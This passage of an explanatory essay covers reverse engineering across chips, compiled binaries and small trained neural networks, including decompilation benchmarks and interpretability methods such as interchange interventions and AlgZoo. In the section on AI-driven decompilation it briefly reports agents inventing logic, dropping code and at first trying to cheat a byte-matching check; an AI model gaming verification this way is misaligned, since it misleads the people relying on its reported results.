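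One analysis, which other researchers had already tried on part of the chip, sorted the transistors into types by their connections. It found one type that holds data in time with the chip's clock, two that mostly invert signals, and another that controls how three registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. These types do differ in role, but physically the chip has only one type of transistor, and Jonas and Kording didn't think the groups brought them anywhere near explaining how the processor works.

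They then disabled the transistors one at a time and tried to start three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Neuroscientists do something similar when they study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and the remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. Some of these stopped only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that they were specific to that game.

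Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong, because the transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders. The instructions for Donkey Kong were in the game cartridge, and another cartridge would make the same transistors do something else. A transistor may have been necessary for only one game because the other two didn't use the operation it supports while starting up. "Part of an adder" is a better description because it holds for any game, including those the researchers didn't try.

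Recordings of the chip's activity were just as misleading. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared the count with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, as cells in the visual system do. None of the five examples they show had a direct role in setting the brightness. The correlation probably arose because the transistors' activity and the picture both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

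Several further analyses gave results that would look familiar in a paper about brains:

- Pairs of transistors in a group of 64 were nearly uncorrelated, yet the group as a whole was far from independent.
- Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms of its own, which were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it.
- A method called Granger causality, which asks whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, a store for results. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
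- A summary of all the activity in six components picked out the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These are important signals, but finding them doesn't explain what the processor does with the data.

One reply is that brains differ from chips because neurons are noisy and have far more inputs than transistors, and because brains evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but see little reason to think the methods would work better on a brain. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, argues that damage is more informative in brains because it tends to change behaviour gradually, while a damaged chip either runs or crashes. In an experiment on zebrafish larvae, destroying small groups of neurons changed how the fish swam, and in one case made them swim more often. However, researchers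 can still misidentify what a damaged part does when the effect is gradual, and Benster concedes that destroying cells group by group would not reveal how a processor works.

Benster's other reply is that better methods were available. A researcher could vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, then do the same with a few connected transistors to identify logic gates, and then with larger circuits such as adders. The wiring would show how the circuits fit together. Jonas and Kording themselves think that removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of starting a game. Engineers already work much as Benster suggests. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) recalls the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's older comparison of how engineers and biologists study a radio. The engineer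 understands it by tracing its parts and drawing a circuit diagram, while the biologist takes a hundred radios, snips a part out of each and listens to what happens.

This second reply seems right about chips, and it limits what the study shows about reading code. Except for sorting transistors by their connections, every analysis relied on recording the chip or damaging it while it ran three games. None of the analyses involved searching the wiring for an adder, which someone who knows binary arithmetic could have recognised. Such a search does require guessing which transistors form a unit, and Benster acknowledges that nobody knows whether the brain has such units.

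### What a compiler discards

Most commercial software reaches its users as a binary, a file of instructions that a compiler has produced for a certain kind of processor. Suppose that a programmer wrote this function in the language C:

```
int total_due(struct invoice *inv) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < inv->count; i++)
        sum += inv->item[i].price * inv->item[i].quantity;
    return sum;
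}
```

A decompiler might turn the compiled function back into this:

```
int sub_401a20(int *a1) {
    int v2 = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < a1[0]; i++)
        v2 += a1[2*i + 1] * a1[2*i + 2];
    return v2;
}
```

Both versions multiply numbers in pairs and add up the products. The second no longer shows that the numbers are prices and quantities on an invoice. They could equally be weights on a beam and their distances from the pivot, in which case the function would compute a turning force. The decompiler generated the names `a1` and `v2`, and it made `sub_401a20` from the function's address.

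Besides names and comments, compilation discards the types of variables, the boundaries between functions, and structures such as loops, as Abusabha and Hwang (2026) point out in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*. The processor doesn't need any of these. It has no instruction for a `for` loop, only comparisons and jumps between addresses.

The operations, the constants, the layout of data in memory and any text that the program displays all remain, because the machine needs them to do the job. If the program prints "Amount due" before the function's result, a reader can infer that the function deals with money. Such text helps much as the inscriptions on the Antikythera mechanism do, although someone who wanted to mislead the reader could have written it differently.

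A traditional decompiler such as Hex-Rays or Ghidra rebuilds the lost structure in stages. It first splits the bytes into instructions and translates these into an intermediate language. It then maps the possible jumps, so that a jump back to an earlier comparison shows up as a loop. Next it traces where each value comes from and how the program uses it. For example, a value used as an address must be a pointer, so the decompiler declares it with an asterisk, as in `*a1`. Finally, it writes the result as structured text. Maurice Halstead showed in the 1960s that such translation was possible, and the staged design dates from the 1990s. Since 2018, researchers have also trained neural networks to translate instructions directly into source text.

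### Checking a rebuilt program byte for byte

Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games have an unusually strict test for their work. They compile the reconstructed code with the original compiler and settings, and it passes if the new binary matches the shipped one byte for byte. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* calls this matching decompilation, and Abusabha and Hwang describe a research system whose developers define "perfect decompilation" the same way.

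A matching binary is stronger evidence than any amount of playtesting, because identical binaries behave identically on the same machine for every input, including rare ones that no tester would try. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can decide whether two different programs compute the same function. The test avoids this problem by checking only whether two files are identical, which is trivial. But it also rejects many correct programs, because a faithful rewrite fails if it compiles to slightly different instructions.

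The test cannot detect a wrong name. If someone renamed `price` to `weight` and `quantity` to `distance` throughout the invoice program, the compiler would produce the same instructions, so the program would still match. Awkward code can also match. Lewis's *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* describes functions, many of them rebuilt by Anthropic's model Claude, that matched but relied on "control flow no human would willingly write". A matching reconstruction thus recovers what the program does and the steps it takes, but the binary doesn't determine which of the many matching source texts the programmer wrote.

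*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) shows the value of the test by describing an attempt to do without it. Heumann set AI agents to work on a popular shooting game, and within a month they had decompiled about 80 per cent of it. The game would start, show its menu and load maps. The code was very readable but "semantically wrong". The agents had got types and data layouts wrong, invented some logic, and left out other parts they treated as unnecessary. They had also replaced direct access to certain settings with far slower table lookups.

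Another agent reviewed the work, but it tended to accept any justification in the first agents' comments without checking the original. Experimenters found the same weakness with misleading names, though here nobody had planted the misleading text. Heumann's team then added an automatic check that compared each function with the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat the check. After three months, 99 per cent of the functions were present and 83 per cent matched byte for byte.

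AI agents quickly took over this kind of work. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, at first used them as research assistants and thought that matching decompilation by agents alone was a long way off. In late 2025, the matched share of Lewis's Snowboard Kids 2 project rose from 25 to 45 per cent in about two weeks. Simon Willison attributed the jump to a new version of Claude and to letting it work unattended on the simplest functions first. In October 2026 TechSpot reported milestones for GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo, but cautioned that volunteers had spent five or six years on many such projects, with AI finishing the last part.

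The same month, the website decomp.dev, where hobbyists followed the progress of these projects, announced that it would close. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes its administrator, who wrote that matching a moderately large game used to take several people years, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had sped this up enormously. The administrator complained that AI had broken the community because people were using it to finish other people's projects or to release barely working versions of their games.

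### Recovering names and types

To measure how well a tool recovers names, researchers have to start from programs whose source code they have, because a stripped binary doesn't contain the original names. *REBENCH* (Won, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compiles each program twice, once with its names and types attached and once without. It records which name and type belong to each byte of a function's local memory, then looks up the same bytes in the version without names. This works even when the decompiler misreads the layout, as in one example where it turns a structure with three parts into three unrelated variables.

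Compiled code gives better evidence for a variable's type than for its name. If a program always reads four bytes from a certain place and adds them to other numbers, this limits what type they can have, but the name the programmer chose has no such effect on the program's behaviour. Even so, the model in *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019), trained on a collection of 164,632 binaries, predicted the exact original variable name up to 74.3 per cent of the time.

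That figure looks surprisingly high next to one that Won and colleagues quote from another study, in which two developers had only a 6.9 per cent chance of picking the same name for the same function. Variable names are often easier to predict, because many programmers use the same ones, such as `i` for a loop counter. Programmers also copy functions from one program to another, so a function and its name may already be in a model's training data. Scores also depend heavily on the test. Won and colleagues mention a tool for naming functions that scored 0.715 out of 1 on its developers' own data, but 0.05 in a comparison by the developers of a rival tool, which scored 0.351.

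An exact match may also be the wrong goal. If a tool suggests `calculate` where the programmer wrote `compute`, it has correctly identified what the function does, but the name is still marked wrong. Tests of understanding avoid this problem because their questions are about what the program does.

### People and AI models with the same binaries

Earlier studies found that human reverse engineers explore a program, form hypotheses about it and then test them. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 people with nine AI models on two small programs, one that handles requests over a private protocol and one that manages encrypted files. Both groups could read the decompiled code but not run it. Another model, GPT-5.1, marked their reports on seven points, such as whether they had found how the program generates a password, and agreed with human markers about 94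 per cent of the time.

| Reader | Protocol program | File manager |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The three best models did about as well as the best people and took around 11 minutes per program, while the people needed 75 and 47. People kept returning to functions they had already read, renaming them as they began to understand them, whereas the strong models read widely and rarely went back.

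Some of the models' identifications depended on knowledge from outside the code, as with the Moon and the gears. The protocol program uses a published cipher called TEA, which adds 2,654,435,769 in every round. A reader who knows the cipher can identify it from this constant and a few lines of arithmetic, although other algorithms use the same number. A reader who didn't know TEA could still describe the steps, but would have no reason to connect them with encryption methods in other programs.

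Doria and colleagues also gave the models the original source text, names included, instead of the decompiled version. The average score across all nine models rose by 0.8 points on one program and 0.6 on the other. There was no statistically significant change for the three models in the study's frontier group, though two of them had little room to improve. A weak score didn't always mean that a model couldn't understand the code. Gemma 4 scored 3.2 on the protocol program when it had to request functions one at a time, but 6.8 when it received the whole decompiled program at once.

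Both of those programs were small. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 new programs averaging nearly 17,000 lines each and kept them private, so that no model could have been trained on them. They compiled these into 262 binaries and set six tasks for each, such as decoding files in an unknown format, triggering hidden events in a game or undoing the effects of malware. The models could also run the programs, except for some that ran on a remote device, so a high score doesn't show what models can work out from reading the code alone.

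The secrecy made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 both solved every version of a lightly modified public compression program, for two or three dollars and in about ten minutes each. On a new compression program of realistic size, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight versions and GPT-5.5 solved three, at roughly ten times the cost or more. A model can therefore seem to analyse a program that it has mostly recognised. An early build of another program still contained the internal name of a hidden event as readable text, and an agent found the trigger with a text search, without analysing the code. Spence and colleagues removed the name and added a check for similar leaks.

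Names mattered less to stronger models. Removing function names and other symbols lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50 to 71 per cent, and those of three stronger models by 10 to 15 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored effectively the same on both kinds of binary, with 5.39 out of 6 on one and 5.36 on the other. This agrees with Gemini 3 Pro's results on renamed source text. In compiled programs of this size, too, names seem to be helpful but not necessary for a strong enough model.

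Defences designed to prevent reverse engineering hindered some AI models much more than others. Spence and colleagues built 44 of them, including encrypted code that a program decrypts only as it runs. Adding these defences without changing the rest of the build cut Claude Fable 5.1's average score from 5.33 to 0.32 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10 points. Unlike the obfuscation that cryptographers study, such defences have no proof of security, and the program must eventually give the processor instructions it can execute.

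In tests without safety restrictions or a spending limit, GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks in 88.0 per cent of single attempts, and solved 99.2 per cent of the binaries at least once in four attempts. For 69 of the 262 binaries, some attempts succeeded and others failed. Spence and colleagues could tell the successes from the failures because they had written the programs and an automatic grader. Someone who analyses real malware has no grader and, unlike the hobbyists who work on games, usually doesn't try to rebuild the whole program and compare it byte for byte.

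## Small trained networks taken apart

Unlike someone analysing malware, researchers who train a small neural network on a simple task know what function it should compute. If there are few enough inputs, they can run the network on all of them, but they still don't know what algorithm it uses.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

A network that has learned to add three numbers might add the first two and then the third. To test this, a researcher has to say which units hold the sum of the first two, and then interfere with those units.

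The researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 7 and records the activations of the chosen units. Then the researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3, but overwrites those units with the recorded activations. If the units hold the sum of the first two numbers, the network should now add 9 to 3 and output 12. If they hold the sum of the last two, it should add 12 to 1 and output 13. If it still outputs 6, the units probably hold neither sum.

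This swap is an interchange intervention. To score an explanation, researchers make the same swap in the proposed algorithm and compare its output with the network's. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define it over all pairs of inputs, so a network with four possible inputs allows 16 swaps for each variable. For larger networks, researchers usually estimate IIA from a random sample of swaps.

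A researcher can also start from the network instead of an algorithm, removing units and connections and checking whether the remaining part, called a circuit, still performs the task. The circuit error is the share of inputs for which the circuit and the full network give different outputs. Once the error is low, the researcher tries to work out what each unit in the circuit computes.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) distinguishes methods that intervene on a network from those that only observe its weights and activations. Observation alone can mislead, as it did with the processor whose transistors seemed to respond to a pixel's brightness. Intervening on a unit can show that it affects the output, and whether it does so in the way an explanation predicts.

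### Addition on a circle

In 2023 Neel Nanda and four colleagues published what became the standard example of taking a trained network apart. They studied a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Adding hours on a clock works the same way, with 12 in place of 113. The network had trained on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs of numbers.

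The network places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network stores the cosine and sine of this angle. It then combines the values for a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) - sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
```

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

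```
cos(w(a + b - c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
```

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder, because a + b − c is then a multiple of 113 and the angle is a whole number of turns. For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights and compute the score as a weighted sum.

A single circle isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the correct one. If k is 14, an answer that is off by 8 gives an angle of 112/113 of a full turn and a score of 0.998. The network avoids this problem by adding the scores from several circles with different values of k. With k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the correct answer scores 5 and the one that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

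Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the weights and tested their role by removing some of them. When they removed the waves at the few important frequencies, the network failed, and when they removed the others, its predictions improved. The network had memorised its training pairs long before it could add new ones. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they could see the trigonometric algorithm forming in the weights well before the network's accuracy on new pairs suddenly rose.

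According to IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, some networks trained on the same task use this algorithm, called the Clock, while others use a less intuitive one called the Pizza, or something more complex still. On an ordinary clock face, the Pizza finds the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, that point lies in the direction halfway between 12 and 1, and doubling the direction gives 1 o'clock, the correct sum. An average is easier for a network to compute than a product. But if the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, the halfway point is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read, so the network has to rely on its other circles.

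The Clock and Pizza algorithms both arrange the numbers in circles, so finding circles in the weights doesn't settle which one a network uses. In the Pizza algorithm, but not the Clock, the score for the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are. Researchers who know about both algorithms can test for this difference, but someone who had thought only of the Clock might have stopped after finding the circles.

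### Two explanations of networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set that meets certain conditions, such as allowing every element to be undone. Another example is combining permutations, or rearrangements, of objects. Five objects in a row have 120 permutations. A network that receives two of these, a and b, has to output ab, the single permutation equivalent to applying b and then a.

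Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks learn tasks such as combining two permutations, a and b, by multiplying matrices. In a simplified version with five objects, each permutation is a 5 × 5 table of 0s and 1s that shows which object goes to which position. Multiplying the tables for a and b gives the table for the combined permutation, ab. The network then compares this table with the one for each candidate answer c and counts the objects that both send to the same position. The count is 5 only if c is the right answer. The matrices in the actual proposal are smaller or more abstract, but the scoring works in a similar way.

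The same year, Dashiell Stander and colleagues took apart networks trained on permutations of five and six objects and described a different algorithm. On their account, the units sort permutations into sets called cosets. For example, one coset contains the 24 permutations of five objects that move the first object to position 3. If b belongs to this set, and a moves whatever is in position 3 to position 4, then ab moves the first object to position 4. Each unit only has to detect whether ab belongs to one such set, which doesn't require multiplying matrices, and the outputs of many units together identify ab.

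Each entry in the simplified table is the answer to one of the coset questions, so it makes sense that both accounts found support. They predict the same output and much of the same structure in the weights, but differ on the intermediate steps. Stander and colleagues presented this difference as a warning that it is hard to tell when an explanation of a network is right.

In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues tested the two 2023 explanations by trying to turn each into a proof that a network is accurate. For five objects there are 120² = 14,400 pairs of permutations, so running a network on every pair proves how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of how it works. An explanation that correctly identifies structure in the weights should allow a shorter proof that skips most of the pairs. Neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues then found further structure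 in the networks and combined it with parts of both explanations. Their proof took about a third as long as trying every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained.

Proving a guarantee from an explanation is a stricter test than asking whether the explanation looks plausible or predicts the effects of some interventions, because anything the explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee. However, a failed proof does not show that the explanation is wrong. For the other 55 per cent of the networks, the proof may have failed because the networks used a different algorithm, or only because its estimates were too cautious.

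### Counting every explanation

The dispute over permutations involved two explanations that people happened to think of. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how many explanations pass the usual tests, so they chose networks small enough to check nearly all the candidates. Their main example is a network with two inner layers of three units each that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when its two inputs differ. The candidates were combinations of logic gates, and the question was which gates the network used and where.

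Méloux and colleagues first ran every circuit as if it were a complete network. In one trained network, 85 different circuits computed XOR without error. The researchers then looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, so that its activation always matched the gate's output for the inputs it received. Each circuit had 535.8 valid readings on average, for a total of 45,543. The count excludes readings that merely swap 0 and 1, so the ambiguity between AND and OR from relabelling voltages doesn't explain these numbers.

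They also started from algorithms, writing two candidates by hand, looking for units that could hold the intermediate results, and measuring the IIA. Both algorithms reached a perfect score, and after removing redundant matches, there were 159 ways to fit them to the network. The circuit, the interpretation of a circuit, the algorithm, and the algorithm's location in the network therefore all turned out not to be unique.

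A second XOR network shows where so many readings come from. It had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings, and Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one of those circuits. In some of these, the first unit is on unless both inputs are 1 (NAND), and the second is on only if both inputs are 0 (NOR). A later unit receives both results. One reading takes it to be on when either of the earlier units is on, and another takes it to copy the first and ignore the second:

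| Network's inputs | First unit (NAND) | Second unit (NOR) | Either unit on | Copy of first unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| never occurs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two readings differ only in the last row, a combination that no input can produce. Other readings differ over which activations count as 1. The first unit is a NAND gate if the boundary between 0 and 1 is at −0.003, but a NOR gate if it is at 0.321. The second unit also switches between NAND and NOR when its boundary moves. In twelve of the 24 readings, the first unit is a NAND gate and the second is a NOR gate, and in the other twelve the gates are swapped. The gate with three voltage levels raised the same problem.

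Many of these readings are therefore minor variants, and an observer who reported any of them would predict the network's outputs correctly. Each of the 85 circuits is evidence that a certain part of the network is sufficient to compute XOR, and all 85 claims can be true at once. They conflict only if someone adds that the network's answer actually comes from one part and not the others. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers often assume this without saying so, in phrases such as "discover the circuit".

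### Larger networks and other tasks

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on single logic gates and varied the number of units in each inner layer. Increasing the units from two to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. The counts of circuit readings are too low, because the search only covered circuits that omit more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one way to fit an algorithm.

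Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate. The number fell until there were about four gates, then stopped falling significantly. Méloux and colleagues had expected the decrease, because a network that computes more has less spare capacity. It gives some reason to hope that large networks, which learn many tasks, are less ambiguous than the results for small networks suggest.

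The ambiguity persisted in the one larger network that Méloux and colleagues tried, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't list its circuits, so they examined only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the full network has at least 3,209. Language models are far larger and have a different architecture, and the researchers acknowledge that their results may not carry over. But they think anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at scale should have to demonstrate it.

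Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if the purpose is to predict or control a network and several explanations do this equally well. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, describe different quantities but give identical predictions. They also consider stricter tests for someone who wants to know which algorithm a network really uses. One is to prefer the simplest explanation, but simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they see no good reason to reject a quite different candidate because it has one more unit. Another is to require an explanation to account for everything it leaves out. This seems more promising, and the proof by Wu and colleagues is an example, since unexplained parts of the network weakened their guarantee.

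### When the mapping does the work

Méloux and colleagues used simple mappings between units and gates. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions and with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm can be mapped onto any network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). IIA therefore hardly tests anything unless the mapping is restricted.

The trick is easiest to see when a network's activations differ for every input, as they nearly always do. A complicated enough mapping can identify the input from the activations and compute the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. When someone changes one of the variables, the mapping can translate the change into activations that make the network give the output the algorithm requires. The network contributes little beyond a distinct pattern for each input, like the rock in Putnam's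 argument.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went shopping, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. An untrained model can't do this, yet with a flexible mapping, an algorithm for the task reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings, which rotate or stretch the activations but can't contain an algorithm of their own. But the definition of IIA doesn't require linear mappings, and a network might store information in a form that none of them can find. Sutter and colleagues conclude that nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a mapping to allow. The XOR experiments also show that even a strict limit wouldn't make explanations unique.

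In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to identify it. Their method makes variants of a network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether the network's activations, allowing for linear transformations, are more similar to those of its variants or to those of the other network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, the variants should be the closer match about half the time, which gives a score close to 1. If the variants are always the closer match, the score is 0.

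Sun and Toneva tested this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, turned each into a network, and generated 100 variants of each network, so they knew which algorithm every network used. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The method therefore detected whether two algorithms differed and by how much.

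Sun and Toneva then applied their method to language models completing sentences like the one about John and Mary. GPT-2 models scored 0.73 when compared with each other, and Pythia models scored 0.92, but comparisons between the two families scored 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. If the result is right, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion. The evidence is weaker than for the hand-written networks because Sun and Toneva made the variants using circuits that the earlier studies had identified, and other circuits might also have passed the same tests.

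### An explanation that predicts the error rate

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that have learned simple tasks. The Center judges an explanation of a network by whether it leads to a good estimate of how often the network is right, rather than by whether it is the only possible explanation.

The estimate must be mechanistic, meaning it must follow from the network's structure without extrapolating from examples. The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For instance, a network's low error rate on 100 random inputs doesn't count as a reason to expect few errors in general.

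The Center uses two measures of an estimate's quality. The first compares its average squared error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) use the term "matching sampling principle" for the belief that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling. The second measure, surprise accounting, is harder to satisfy.

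One family of networks in AlgZoo finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these networks has 10 weights and reads two numbers, x0 and then x1, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The Center's researchers understood it well enough to write a perfect version by hand. It has two units, p and q, which change as each number arrives:

```
after x0:  p = max(0, x0)             q = max(0, -x0)
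after x1:  p = max(0, -p + q + x1)    q = max(0, p - q - x1)     (using the old p and q)
scores:    position 0 = p - q         position 1 = q - p
```

After the first step, p − q always equals x0. After the second, p is therefore the amount by which x1 exceeds x0, and q is the amount by which x0 exceeds x1, with each set to zero if there is no excess. If x0 is 3 and x1 is 5, p ends at 2 and q at 0, so position 0, which holds the smaller number, gets the higher score.

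The trained network's weights have the same signs but less tidy sizes. Suppose x0 is positive. Once the units are rescaled, p ends as the amount by which x1 exceeds r·x0, and q as the amount by which x1 falls short of s·x0, where r is at most 1 and s is at least 1. Whatever the exact weights, the network correctly picks position 0 if x1 is greater than s·x0, since only p is on, and position 1 if x1 is less than r·x0, since only q is on.

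Between these limits both units are on, and the answer depends on whether a0·x0 is greater than a1·x1, where a0 and a1 are combinations of the weights. The network would make no errors if a0 and a1 were equal, and they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. On a plot of x0 against x1, the network's boundary therefore misses the correct diagonal by half that, or 1/4,096 of a radian. The same happens when x0 is negative, so the network is wrong in two thin wedges with a total angle of 1/2,048 of a radian. The test inputs come from a normal distribution that makes every direction equally likely, so the error rate is 1/2,048 divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Finding this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of inputs.

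Surprise accounting adds up the improbability of the facts an explanation relies on, counting n bits for a fact with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of being true. The Center's researchers counted 14 bits for the signs of ten weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1, 4 bits for four comparisons between coefficients, and 11 bits for each of two pairs of coefficients that matched to within 1 part in 2,048. These facts total 40 bits and leave almost nothing surprising about the network's accuracy. The researchers call a network fully understood if the total is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. They think 40 is plausibly about right here, since training probably had to balance the two pairs of coefficients to make the network so accurate.

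The same analysis would not count as understanding in a deeper network. It goes through each possible combination of on and off units, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the list. For long lists, the explanation would soon take more bits to write down than the weights.

### A network with 432 weights

The next network the Center studied in this family reads three numbers, has 32 weights and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries between its units to reduce the number of cases, and their estimate was about as efficient as sampling. This network is the largest they believed they more or less fully understood, though they were less sure of this than with the smaller one.

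They also spent much effort on a network that reads ten numbers, with 16 units and 432 weights, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Some of its units have clear roles. Units 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 takes the sum of the two old values, and unit 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero. For the numbers 3, 5, 4 and 9, this gives:

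| New number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Three more units compare the newest number with a maximum of this kind, and for two of them the maximum leaves out one particular recent number. Leaving a number out is useful because the result differs from the overall maximum only if the omitted number was the largest, and then it is the second-largest. The Center's researchers used this idea to build by hand a network that is right 99 per cent of the time, though it needs 22 units.

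The researchers still couldn't explain the trained network to their own standard. The other 11 units are mostly too densely interconnected to separate, and the researchers couldn't match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. The roles they did find are approximate, and the errors matter more in units that depend on many others. They write that estimating this network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as sampling does would be a major breakthrough.

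The Center needs a strict standard because it wants to predict rare failures in AI systems. An account of what a network usually does isn't enough for that, since the failures may come from the parts that the account treats as noise. A looser standard would accept any account that describes a real pattern in Dennett's sense. The finding that five of the units track running maxima would meet it, because it is shorter than a list of activations and helps to predict them. The 4.7 per cent of wrong answers may then have no explanation beyond many small imprecisions.

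### Later attempts

People who took up the challenge have found more structure in the 432-weight network. One person closely fitted the activations of four units with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest arrived. The formula describes what these units do but only partly explains how the weights produce that behaviour, and it leaves out ten other units. In the abstract of an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

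Automatic methods have done better on other small networks. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time like those above, on 62 simple tasks. Their program converted the networks' activations into whole numbers, treated each network as a machine with a limited number of states, and searched for short formulas that describe its steps. It produced working Python code for 32 of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 30, but failed on 13 that the program solved. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Bakalova (2026) describes a way to rewrite small transformers as readable programs in a language whose operations imitate the parts of a transformer. This worked for networks that were trained on simple algorithmic tasks and could also handle longer inputs than those they had trained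 on.

These successes probably depend on the kind of network. If a network's activations fall into a few distinct states, or if it has learned a rule that works at any length, a short program can describe it well. A network that keeps running maxima of arbitrary real numbers, and gets one answer in twenty wrong, has no small set of states, and a short program that solved the same task wouldn't reproduce its mistakes.

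The Center has focused on extending its estimates from random weights to trained ones. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares this plan to a proof by induction in which random weights are part of the first step, and expects the second step to be much harder.

AI's main contribution to this work has been a negative result. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) conjectured in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that a mechanistic estimate can always do slightly better than random sampling. They had worked on the conjecture for about six months when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which claims only that a mechanistic estimate can always do as well as random sampling.

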